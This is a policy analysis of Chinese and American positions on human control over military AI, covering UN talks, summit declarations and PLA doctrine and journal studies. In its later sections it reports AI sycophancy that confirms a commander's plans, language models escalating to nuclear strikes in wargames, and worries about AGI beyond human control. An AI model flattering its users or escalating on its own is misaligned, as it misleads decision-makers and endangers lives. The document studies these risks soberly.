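2. By Thursday evening, square brackets surrounded all the operative parts, which meant that states had not agreed on them. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". A new sentence implied that the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law.
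3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached.
4. Overnight, supporters of a treaty gave up the promise of a protocol, and then any decision on whether the instrument would bind states. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
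5. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The members therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it is binding.

The main finding, that Russia refused the word "negotiate", has support beyond Løvold. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Delegates told each other that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. This could be both true and a convenient tactic, since delegates in Geneva can't argue with officials in Moscow.

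How much the United States was to blame is less clear. Løvold says both the United States and Russia weakened the text, but he attributes the last refusals to Russia. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) adds that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. It is hard to know whether American diplomats would have blocked the 2:00 draft if Russia had accepted it.

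Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference considered it a significant step forward after more than ten years. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. That is most of the CCW's membership, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough.

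Løvold, ABC News and Jurist do not report anything that China said or did at the conference. It may have argued for its usual conditions without attracting attention, or quietly supported either side. It also had little reason to press its position, because the outcome keeps the talks in the CCW, preserves consensus and gives states two more years to argue about definitions, all of which China had asked for. Russia was objecting loudly, so a state that preferred delay could stay silent. None of this shows that China wanted the mandate to fail or that it supported a treaty.

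### Summits on responsible military AI

A separate series of summits, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), produces declarations that governments can decline to sign. The declarations cover decision-support software as well as weapons.

The Netherlands and South Korea organized the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. China and the United States both endorsed its "call to action", a broad appeal for responsible use that set no level of human control. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

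Seoul alone is weak evidence that Washington accepts rules for military AI and Beijing doesn't, because the other two summits don't fit that pattern. The United States had the same directive on autonomous weapons in 2024 and in February 2026, so its change of mind about signing reflects a new administration's view of international commitments more than any change in who approves a strike. China's refusal in Seoul could also have had diplomatic causes, since the United States and its allies had played a large part in the process and China generally argues that the UN should lead.

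The United States also leads its own declaration on responsible military AI, which China has not joined. It is difficult to tell whether China objects to the declaration's content, to accepting a text drafted by an American government, or both.

### What Biden, Trump and Xi agreed

Direct talks between the United States and China have produced one clear statement about human control. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and the White House announced that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence in developing military AI.

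This commitment was newer for China than for the United States, which had made a similar promise in 2022. It covers only the decision to launch, so AI could still watch for incoming missiles, estimate how many there are and recommend a response, and the leader who decides might have only minutes to question the result. The statement gives neither country a way to check the other's compliance. It also doesn't apply to a drone over the Taiwan Strait unless the drone carries a nuclear weapon. Still, Chinese leaders accepted a limit on the most dangerous decision, in words that an American president could cite to them later. That is some evidence against the idea that they want to automate everything they can.

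The November 2026 talks between Donald Trump and Xi in Shenzhen are harder to interpret. After a summit in September, the United States had announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

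Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

Bessent may have accurately described something Trump and Xi said to each other, since leaders often agree on things their staff never write down. But without a text, neither government has to explain what "involved" means. An officer who switches on an interceptor battery and then watches thirty engagements is involved, as is one who gives a tank-hunting drone its search area. If such involvement is enough, both countries could keep the promise without changing any weapon. If Bessent meant that a person must approve each use of force, the United States would have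 accepted a stricter rule than the one in its own directive, which seems unlikely for an unpublished remark.

### Chinese criticism of the United States

Chinese officials make accusations similar to those American officials make about China, but their UN papers usually don't name a country. In the April 2025 submission, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs urged all states, "especially those major countries", not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It also warned against using AI as a tool for invasion and "pursuing hegemony". China habitually uses "hegemony" to mean American dominance, so most diplomats would have understood this as a reference to the United States.

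China's defense ministry has been more direct. In March 2026, during the American war with Iran, its spokesman Jiang Bin criticized the US military's use of AI, warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, and brought up the film *The Terminator*.

These criticisms serve China's interests, since it is trying to catch up with American forces and would benefit if they slowed down, but the criticisms may still be sincere. American warnings about Chinese killer robots also help to justify American budgets, and some of the people who give them are plainly worried. The exchange shows that each government finds it useful to present itself as the one that keeps humans in charge. Chinese officials would find it awkward to publicly praise a weapon for removing human control.

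### Reading intentions from diplomacy

A promise reveals more about a government's intentions when keeping it requires a real sacrifice, such as giving up a blinding laser that was already on sale. China's five traits reveal little about what it plans to build, because it makes no real sacrifice by giving up weapons that nobody can stop, that kill regardless of target and that evolve unpredictably. Its definition of acceptable weapons is more useful because it shows that China wants to remain free to field weapons that choose targets while a person supervises. The United States has kept the same freedom.

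These statements can matter even if they are insincere. A government that has called for human control for years gives its rivals, and perhaps its own officials, something to cite when a weapon seems to break the principle. States also sometimes come to accept rules that they first endorsed for show. But the statements have more effect when outsiders can see the weapon's design and know who approved it, and China does not publish that information.

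China's diplomats in Geneva may not know the PLA's plans either. They mostly work for the Foreign Ministry, while the PLA answers to the Central Military Commission. American diplomats also work outside the Pentagon, but their central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from a public directive that binds American commanders. China has published no comparable order linking "always under human control" to what a battery commander may do during a drone attack.

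## What Chinese doctrine and military theory say about command

The PLA's writing for its own officers is a better guide to its thinking than Chinese diplomats' statements to the UN. The most authoritative texts call for more AI, more unmanned weapons and firm party control, but don't specify who must approve an attack. Individual officers and scholars are more explicit in signed articles. Some argue that a human must always command, while others expect combat to become too fast for people to follow.

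### How much authority each text has

Xi Jinping's instructions carry the most authority. In a 2017 speech, he called for faster intelligentization and told the PLA to achieve basic mechanization by 2020, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. He was asking for AI while the PLA was still finishing the stage based on engines and armor. At the next party congress, in October 2022, he called on the PLA to "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces".

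On July 30, 2026, Xi led a Politburo study session on military modernization. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and the gradual creation of an intelligent military system, with combat capability as the test of success. Neither this account nor Xinhua's longer Chinese readout mentions human control of weapons, but both are short summaries, so the omission is weak evidence of what Xi thinks about it.

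The Chinese readout includes an old party principle that the gun must always obey the party, which concerns the loyalty of the armed forces. A drone that finds and attacks tanks on its own is consistent with this principle if it attacks what a loyal commander sent it to attack, but not if it malfunctions. The principle gives the PLA a strong reason to want reliable machines and a weaker reason to want a person to control every shot.

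The orders of the Central Military Commission rank below Xi's instructions. The most important of these orders are the "military strategic guidelines", which serve as China's formal military strategy. Joel Wuthnow, an analyst at the US National Defense University, wrote in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (2021) that the commission had not published them in recent years.

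The best-known public text is *Science of Military Strategy*, the 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University, which trains commanders ranked senior colonel and above. Wuthnow considers the book teaching material rather than doctrine itself, but thinks it probably draws on classified documents.

The 2020 edition covers AI more than the 2017 one. It describes the "intelligentized features" of modern war as increasingly apparent, and most chapters on the individual services now call for intelligentized capabilities. The navy chapter, for example, used to concentrate on mechanized and informatized systems and now calls for "intelligentized equipment". Much of this describes what the PLA should acquire. Its approach to command is the centralized one Mayer described.

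The new edition also has a section on political work in wartime. It predicts that enemies will put more effort into psychological warfare and inciting defections as war becomes intelligentized, and it therefore calls for the party to keep a firm hold on what its troops think. This concern suggests that the army still expects to have many people in it.

Rules on who approves a missile launch belong in texts on campaigns and tactics rather than in books on strategy. Wuthnow found that the public texts of this kind were old. The latest edition of *Science of Campaigns* dated from 2006, years before modern machine learning. In November 2020 the commission issued a new outline for joint operations, but it did not publish the text.

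Signed articles have the least authority. *China Military Science* is a journal of the Academy of Military Sciences, which works directly for the Central Military Commission. *PLA Daily* and the navy's newspaper, *People's Navy*, reach many more soldiers. Editors check that articles in *PLA Daily* fit party positions, but authors can still disagree, as Liang and Hong did. Publication shows that the party tolerates an opinion, but not that anyone has adopted it.

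### No public counterpart to the Pentagon's directive

China does not appear to have published any military rule comparable to Directive 3000.09. Its UN papers define autonomous weapons and propose a standard for human involvement, but they do not specify whose permission a PLA officer needs.

The PLA may well have internal rules, because it fields air-defense missiles, and any army that does so needs instructions on when a crew may switch them to automatic. It also keeps its most important strategic documents secret, so the lack of a public directive is weak evidence that no secret one exists. Nine years ago, in 2017, Kania wrote that the PLA did not seem to have a formal AI strategy and that its technical officers and commanders probably held different views.

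When an American official claims that a weapon complies with policy, critics can read the policy and dispute the claim. Secrecy prevents anyone outside the Chinese system from doing this with a PLA weapon. It also means that a Chinese theorist who writes that humans must stay in control cannot cite a public order specifying how.

### The argument for a human commander

The argument that Lim found in *PLA Daily*, that only a commander can bear the responsibility of war, rules out a war that no officer is commanding, but it is compatible with delegating a great deal to machines. A brigade commander already answers for thousands of soldiers without approving their individual shots, and could answer for a thousand drones in the same way.

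*PLA Daily* has also used the formula "humans plan, AI executes", in which a commander chooses the aim and general idea of an operation and AI turns it into action. How much control humans give up depends on what "executes" means. AI might only calculate fuel loads and timetables, or it might assign the targets and attack them. On the broader meaning, humans stay in charge of planning but machines do the killing, which worries Western critics more.

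Zhang (2024) gives a more philosophical version in *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, a *People's Navy* article translated by the US Naval War College. Zhang opposes both contempt for military AI and the belief that it can do anything. He accepts that AI can change the form of war but not its essence, which he calls "the politics of bloodshed". In his view, soldiers and ordinary people still decide the result, as they did for Mao. But he also predicts weapon systems with a weak center or none, which will "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". He evidently thinks people can still decide the outcome of a war in which machines make many of the decisions.

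In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. According to Kania, the PLA held high-level seminars on the match, and influential strategists took it as proof that AI could play an important part in wartime decisions. One commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander.

But Go suits machines very well. Both players can see every stone, the rules never change, and a program can play millions of practice games against itself. A commander sees only part of the battlefield, and the enemy tries to make even that part misleading. The PLA also has little combat data of its own. It can generate data in exercises and simulations, but a simulated enemy does only what its designers thought of. Kania found that some Chinese writers recognize these limits and warn that AI is not "all powerful".

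Deception is a particular danger for a machine that acts quickly. Suppose an enemy learns that Chinese image-recognition software identifies missile launchers by their outline and the heat of their engines, and builds forty plywood launchers with heaters inside. Software with authority to fire might use up forty missiles before an officer noticed that the targets were fake. People fall for decoys too, as NATO pilots did over Kosovo in 1999. But people and software tend to make different mistakes, so a human in the loop may catch a trick designed to fool the software.

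Kania suggests that politics could also make AI hard to adopt for an army that answers to the Communist Party. Her example is from 2017, when the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots, one made by Microsoft, after they criticized the Party, in one case as "corrupt and incompetent".

### The argument that people will be too slow

The opposing argument starts with speed. A 2021 article on the military theory page of *PLA Daily* gives figures for how long armies took to complete the "OODA loop", the cycle in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts.

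| War | Length of the cycle |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Almost real time |

The article concludes that decisions based only on a commander's experience now look slow and dull-witted, and that war is entering an age of instant kills.

The trend is real, but the figures do not show that removing people caused it. The article attributes the last entry to drones that both find and strike targets. Azerbaijan's best-known drone of this kind, the Turkish-made TB2, had a human operator who watched the video and released the weapon. Most of the time saved came from putting the camera and the missile on the same aircraft. The figures also come from very different wars and probably cover different kinds of target, so it would be unwise to extrapolate the trend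 to zero.

Some Chinese military theorists expect a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human thought. According to Kania, they foresee intelligent machines then becoming the main fighters, with people as planners, administrators and commanders.

Kania's description of this future is milder than others often make it sound. Commanders would leave the loop in the sense that they would no longer take part in every decision, but they would keep ultimate authority, which she identifies as the human being "on the loop". She herself infers that the PLA might go further and take people out of the loop altogether, partly because of its focus on speed and partly because she had seen it discuss the law and ethics so little. Her inference is reasonable, since supervision would mean little at that speed, but it goes beyond what she says the theorists propose.

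Another argument for speed rests on the PLA's view of war as a contest between systems, in which the winner paralyzes the network that connects the enemy's sensors, headquarters and weapons. War on the Rocks argues that AI will probably manage such networks, and that only another AI could then analyze and attack them in real time. This is a stronger reason to automate than missile defense is, because a commander fighting an AI-run network would need a machine to make choices for as long as the battle lasts, while a ship's crew needs automatic fire for only a few minutes at a time.

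CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), a survey of Chinese articles by an American research organization, reports that PLA writers imagine a battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy. *People's Navy* published a companion to Zhang's article, on unmanned intelligent forces, which the Naval War College translated and Christopher Sharman, the director of its China institute, summarized. According to his summary, one advantage the article claims for these forces is that they make operations more flexible by "eliminating the need for command and control". That is a remarkable claim for the newspaper of a centralized navy, although Sharman's summary may be blunter than the original.

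### Three phases, ending with the machine

Some Chinese writers describe this future as a series of phases. The clearest account to attract attention abroad is by Wu Mingxi, a senior scientist at the state-owned arms maker Norinco. In 2021 he divided unmanned warfare into three phases.

1. People lead and unmanned systems assist. People control the operation before, during and after the fighting.
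2. Unmanned systems do most of the fighting and usually act by themselves. Human control is limited, but still decisive at key points.
3. People set the rules beforehand, and the machines then fight on their own, with very little human control.

The second phase roughly matches a human on the loop, and in the last phase the human is mostly out of the loop. Against the thirty drones that attacked a base in 100 seconds, a phase-one operator would have to approve every shot. By phase three, the operator would have specified what the battery may shoot at a week before the attack and would not be present when it came.

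Wu's prediction comes closest, of the Chinese texts discussed here, to supporting the claim that China plans to do without a human in the loop, but it is also among the least authoritative. Wu works for a company that sells weapons, and he was predicting where technology would lead, not reporting a decision by the PLA. His last phase also still involves people, since someone has to write the rules. The Pentagon could describe a weapon of this kind as exercising a commander's intent within a set time and area, and approve it.

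### Two articles from 2026

In two 2026 articles in the journal *China Military Science*, people at the same PLA engineering university took different positions on AI's role in command. According to Internetua's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the university, wrote that algorithms should produce the best plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. A group from the university and the National University of Defense Technology instead proposed strengthening decision-making by people and machines together, with algorithms helping commanders handle information and draw up their own plans.

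Zhu's rank and the journal's standing make his article more important than most. He wants the PLA to work with machines to get ahead of an enemy in awareness, command and psychological warfare, and Bloomberg presented both articles as being about helping commanders decide faster. Taken alone, though, his phrase about automating decisions sounds like a plan to replace the commander. He may have meant automating routine choices, such as which radio relay to use when one fails, or the choice of targets. A summary of a summary is not detailed enough to show which he meant.

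### Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng on general AI

The most probing Chinese essay on the subject, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), looks further ahead, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches human intelligence. It filled most of a page of *PLA Daily* on January 21, 2025. Rong and Hu both work at the National Defense University's joint operations college. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargame and has spent years working on computer simulations of war.

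They argue that AI will do more than improve existing weapons, contrary to the common view. AGI would make autonomous weapons faster and smarter, and it would also speed up science. States often fight because they misjudge each other's strength, but they doubt that AGI would end war by preventing such miscalculation. It could reduce some errors, but its workings are opaque and nobody has experience of using it in war, so it would add an "artificial intelligence fog". Better predictions could also make leaders overconfident, and if AGI favors the attacker, each state has a reason to strike first.

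In discussing deterrence, they ask, "Can the authority to fire intelligent weapons be handed over to AGI?" They think the weapons will deter much less if it can't, but if it can, machines with no stake in human life will decide who lives. They mention research in which language models playing a wargame suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral posture.

The first half of this dilemma is less convincing than the second. Rong and Hu take nuclear weapons as their model of an ultimate deterrent, but nuclear weapons have deterred for decades while people held the authority to launch them. An enemy has to believe that retaliation will come, and a slow human decision is good enough if the weapons survive the first attack. The dilemma is more serious for weapons that are useless unless they fire within seconds, such as defenses against a large drone swarm.

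Rong and Hu do not directly answer their question about firing. They worry that people may be unable to supervise something more intelligent than themselves, and cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who has said he knows of no case where the less intelligent party controlled the more intelligent one. Near the end they discuss AI generally, arguing that people cannot outsource all ethical, political and decision-making questions to it, and that "it must remain subject to human control" because someone could misuse it in a moment of passion. They want AI to become a creative partner aligned with human values.

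The essay as a whole is a warning by two people who take the technology very seriously, but it is easy to quote selectively. An American official could quote the question as evidence that China is considering giving AI the authority to fire, and a Chinese diplomat could quote the sentence on human control. The essay ends with two tasks that are in tension, learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an adversary's surprise attack with it.

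The essay's English translator notes that no visible discussion of uncontrollable AGI followed it, and that later PLA writing turned to more practical matters, such as using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. So although the essay is good evidence that senior PLA scholars have thought about losing control of AI, it does little to show that their worries affect the weapons the PLA builds.

### Different dates and different levels

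Much of the apparent conflict between these texts disappears if they are about different periods. An article in *PLA Daily* (2023) contains both views. It says unmanned warfare is still at a fairly low stage and predicts that humans will have much less to do in the combat loop. But it also says manned and unmanned forces fighting together will remain the most effective combination for a long time, partly because people are better at grasping the rhythm of a war.

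That article also mentions the killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020 with a weapon that used AI. According to press accounts, this well-known example of AI at war had a human in the loop. A sniper fired the weapon by satellite link, while software corrected for the delay and the movement of Fakhrizadeh's car.

The texts can also discuss different levels of decision. For example, a PLA brigade might have orders to capture an airfield with the support of 200 drones. The commander decides to attack from the north at dawn and forbids strikes on the terminal, where civilians are sheltering. Software gives each drone a route and a type of target, and during the attack the drones choose which guns and radars to hit. A writer who insists on human command could approve of this because the commander set the aim and the limits, and so could a writer who thinks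 people are too slow to pick individual targets.

But two real disagreements remain, one of them over whether a human must approve firing. In his debate with Liang, Hong wanted humans to keep the "right to fire". If he meant every shot, the drones at the airfield would have to wait for approval. Wu's third phase removes that requirement, and "humans plan, AI executes" may remove it too.

The other is about what happens when the attack doesn't go as planned. Suppose that twenty minutes in, the defenses on the southern side collapse. The brigade could take the airfield quickly by moving its main effort there, but it would have to fire past the terminal. This is plainly a decision for a commander, but it may have to be made within two minutes. Under the responsibility argument, the commander must still make it. If Zhu's real-time automation extends to decisions at this level, the software decides,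 or at least sends the drones before the commander has finished reading its recommendation.

Speed makes it hard to keep strategy separate from tactics. If the defender's AI can rearrange its forces every minute, an attacker who reconsiders every hour will be following an outdated plan. The attacking commander therefore has a reason to let AI choose first the targets, then the timing, then the direction of the attack. Each step can seem like a detail of execution. Chinese authors who say that humans will keep strategy and leave tactics to machines seldom explain where the boundary lies, though how much control humans keep would depend on it.

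The different dates and levels explain much of the inconsistency between these texts, but not all of it. Some of these authors disagree, as officers in most armies do about new weapons.

### American versions of the same forecast

American writers have predicted much the same. In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and the technologist Amir Husain popularized the term "hyperwar" for combat in which AI makes nearly all the decisions. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, repeats the forecast that human decisions "may be almost entirely absent from the OODA loop" because both sides will react almost instantly. It also reports that the idea worries soldiers and scholars.

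Chinese and American writers both use the word "singularity". In *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre uses it for a stage at which AI has changed tactics so much that people can't keep up. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09. He also wrote the preface to Kania's 2017 report on Chinese ideas about the singularity, so he may have taken the term from Chinese theorists. Kania found that the PLA, in turn, took most of its concepts of human-machine teamwork from American writing. The distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop" even appeared in a Chinese patent for a system that lets one person control several drones.

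Scharre urges humility about predictions of this kind, and nobody treats his forecast as proof that the United States has decided to remove humans from its weapons. A signed essay in *PLA Daily* deserves the same caution. It arguably deserves slightly more weight, because the party reviews what the newspaper prints, while an American author can publish what he likes. But a singularity is a prediction about what technology will do to every army, so if it comes true, Chinese and American commanders will have the same problem.

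### AI that flatters commanders

By 2026 the PLA's worries included humans who stay in the loop. On June 9 *PLA Daily* published a warning about AI sycophancy, as reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026). According to the warning, the danger is far greater in war than in daily life.

The article traces the problem to how developers train AI models, including the use of human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more common. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, even if nobody intends it to.

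The *PLA Daily* article warns that as armed forces bring generative AI into command, intelligence and wargaming, it could create an "information cocoon", in which AI confirms a choice the commander has already made and ignores the alternatives. Suppose a general who favors landing at a particular beach asks an AI system to assess it. The system finds the tides acceptable and the defenses thin, and gives less attention to a report of new minefields. The general asks again, more confidently, and gets a more confident answer. The article warns that this could lead to tactical and strategic miscalculation, heavier losses and more collateral damage.

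Flattery by AI is a problem for both Chinese schools of thought. Those who want humans to plan and AI to execute assume that the commander's plan is really his own and that he can judge the machine's advice. A flattering system weakens that judgment while leaving him formally in command. Those who want to automate more could say that a machine with no user to please has nobody to flatter. But someone still has to choose its goals and test whether it works, and a general who wanted it to pass could be flattered then too.

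The warning also shows what the PLA's newspaper considered urgent in 2026. It described generative AI as rapidly entering military decision-making, where a person still receives the advice and gives the order. The general on his way to the mined beach would be obeying an official rule that the final decision belongs to a human commander, because such a rule is easy to obey when AI gives advice and a person gives the order.

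## What counts of Chinese military articles show

A single striking article may not be typical of Chinese military writing, so five studies examined articles in bulk. Lim searched the full text of *PLA Daily* by keyword, and Takagi read a year of its articles on military theory. Sam Bresnick used academic journals for the CSET report on China's military AI roadblocks. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organization RAND, covers both academic journals and news media. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, from Lancaster University in England, examines how American programs have influenced Chinese authors.

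| Study | Sample | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | More than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles, January 2018 to June 2026, of which about 57,000 concern AI, command or party control | Searches for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases | Nobody checked each article's category by hand |
| Takagi | About 370 articles, all those on military theory in *PLA Daily* in 2023 | Reading | One newspaper in one year |
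| CSET | 130 journal articles on military AI, 2020 to 2022, with a focus on 59 | Reading, with a log of each author's concerns | The 59 all discuss obstacles, because that was the reason for choosing them |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries, January 2024 to July 2025 | Review of 16 journals and keyword searches of news media | Sometimes only abstracts; no way to rank articles by importance |
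| *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* | 140 journal articles, 1988 to 2022 | Reading, plus word counts by software | Only articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title |

### Articles that put the commander in charge

Lim counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rather than a machine. Typical phrases were "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop". The number of such articles rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, or about 3.4-fold. Over the same period, the number of articles that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, or about 2.6-fold.

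The newspaper has continued to insist on human command as its AI coverage has expanded, but it has not become much more emphatic about it. Articles that link AI to command roughly tripled in number, and those affirming human command grew only slightly faster. The share of all AI articles affirming human command rose from just under 5% to about 6%, but this is a weaker comparison because the total includes any article that mentions AI, even a report on a warehouse robot, where there is no reason to discuss who orders an attack.

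Keyword searches also produce errors. A search for "human-in-the-loop" could pick up an article that only explains American policy, and Chinese authors may use the phrase more now than they did in 2018. Lim accepts that the counts measure how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way and do not replace a close reading of each article.

We also can't tell from the 153 articles how many others lean the opposite way. In January 2025 *PLA Daily* published an article by Gao and Chen, from an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan. Wang and colleagues translate a passage in which the two describe an "order-dispatch" model of attack that works rather like a delivery app. Headquarters issues a live list of targets, and software compares the available weapons and assigns each strike, "autonomously closing the kill chain". Gao and Chen call this software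 a decision-support system. The passage doesn't specify who draws up the list or whether anyone approves the assignments, so we can't tell from it whether a human is still in the loop.

### Hopes and doubts

Of the roughly 370 theory articles that Takagi read, 132 concerned the military use of AI. Forty of these dealt with decision-making, 27 with unmanned weapons, 14 with influencing what people think and 10 with understanding the battlefield. In 2023, at least, the newspaper's theorists wrote more about helping commanders decide than about unmanned weapons.

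One of their more modest ideas was to train a language model on ancient wars, so that a commander could ask it for cases similar to his own. Those who made the bolder claim that AI might surpass most commanders pointed out that it had outscored 90% of candidates in the American bar exam. This is a weak argument, because exam questions have set answers and candidates don't face an enemy. But 2023 was the first full year of ChatGPT, and many people outside China were reasoning the same way.

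Takagi also found articles in favor of regulating AI by keeping a human in the loop, on the grounds that AI has no ethics or empathy and might kill innocent people indiscriminately. He doesn't say how many there were, so it is hard to tell whether they were common.

Doubts are easier to find in the CSET sample. Of its 59 articles, 20 came from authors affiliated with the PLA, 16 from the defense industry and 12 from civilian universities. The authors complained that AI could not explain its recommendations or tell combatants from civilians, and some worried about automation bias. Most of the authors Bresnick cites thought the new technologies could make crises less stable. This is good evidence that some Chinese experts think about such risks, but it doesn't show how widespread the worry is. Fewer than half of the 130 articles on military AI discussed obstacles. Bresnick treated a recommendation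 to improve something as evidence that the author thought it deficient, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, but it may count some routine suggestions as complaints.

Wang and colleagues found instead that PLA authors in their sample paid little attention to escalation or to AI acting beyond human control. Their sample covers different years, but the choice of journals probably explains more of the difference. The journals include *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, and an engineer writing about radar jamming has little reason to bring up nuclear crises. Wang and colleagues suggest other possible reasons, such as lack of interest or a rule that keeps sensitive topics in classified journals.

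The same authors did find practical worries about people who use AI. Some scholars feared that AI would make errors so unlike human ones that users would overlook them. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argued that users must understand the limits of AI models and establish who is accountable, because the models cannot take responsibility for actions.

### The American example

Of the 140 articles examined in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, 90 mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other countries combined. In the earliest article, from 1988, Qian Xiaojiang was already describing American progress on decision-support systems and urging China to feel "some sense of urgency".

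Few Chinese authors returned to the subject until 2015. The study links their new interest to the Third Offset Strategy, a plan the Pentagon announced in late 2014 to keep America's military lead through new technology, and then to AlphaGo's victories and two White House reports on AI in 2016. China published a national AI plan in 2017. Hu Xiaofeng, who later co-wrote the *PLA Daily* essay on general AI, warned in 2016 that a country that fell behind in intelligentization might never recover, "because war may not give you time to catch up".

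Robert Work was promoting the Third Offset strategy when he predicted that authoritarian states would drift toward full automation. Chinese authors saw the strategy as a reason for China to move faster. So some of the Chinese investment that American officials now cite as a threat was a response to American plans, as the theory of military emulation would predict.

The sample probably exaggerates Chinese enthusiasm, since people who choose to write about an intelligent military tend to believe in it. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, among the few who didn't, warned that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Word counts also measure attention, and an author can mention the Pentagon without wanting to copy it. The study stops at 2022, but Chinese military writing still uses American wars as an example. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*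 that a 2026 *PLA Daily* commentary urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, citing its use in the US-Israeli campaign against Iran.

### What a censored newspaper can prove

*PLA Daily* prints only authorized articles, so they can't show what officers privately believe. Lim therefore treats the count as evidence of institutional commitment, not of sincerity. The Central Military Commission has approved the same position on human command year after year, even while becoming more enthusiastic about AI.

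If officials set the line and editors enforce it, the 153 articles from 2025 are closer to one repeated decision than to 153 independent opinions. The count would be most informative if it changed. For example, a fall to 20 articles in a year when AI coverage was still growing would suggest that the commission was preparing its officers for a different policy.

Lim reports that when the newspaper discusses autonomy, it describes commanders delegating a limited amount and keeping the authority to intervene, which amounts to a human on the loop. The count is therefore evidence that China has not publicly adopted a plan to replace its commanders, but it doesn't show that a PLA officer must approve each shot.

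None of the five studies applies its count to American military articles, so the studies can't show whether *PLA Daily* insists on human command more often than American service journals do. The articles are also a poor guide to what the PLA has in service. Wang and colleagues found many reports of PLA units using AI in logistics, but only concepts for using it to speed up combat decisions. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far AI has spread through China's forces.

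### Can AI make up for weak officers?

China's leadership may look for ways to rely less on human commanders even if a newspaper publishes calls to keep them in command. In *China's AI Arsenal*, a *Foreign Affairs* article based on CSET's study of PLA procurement requests, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) argue that China's leaders don't trust the PLA's chain of command and fear that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. The PLA is developing AI systems that predict an enemy's movements and support decisions. The three authors write that it "may be tempted" to use these as alternatives to a "weak, inexperienced officer corps", and that relying on them too much could lead it to misread military and diplomatic signals.

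The PLA's own opinion of its officers gives this some support. It uses the phrase "the five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces and cope with surprises. Software could plausibly help with all five. But Wang and colleagues, who explain the phrase, treat the use of AI to fix these shortcomings as something to watch for, and don't report that it is happening. Bresnick also points out in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that centralized decision-making may make it harder for the PLA to use decision-support systems well.

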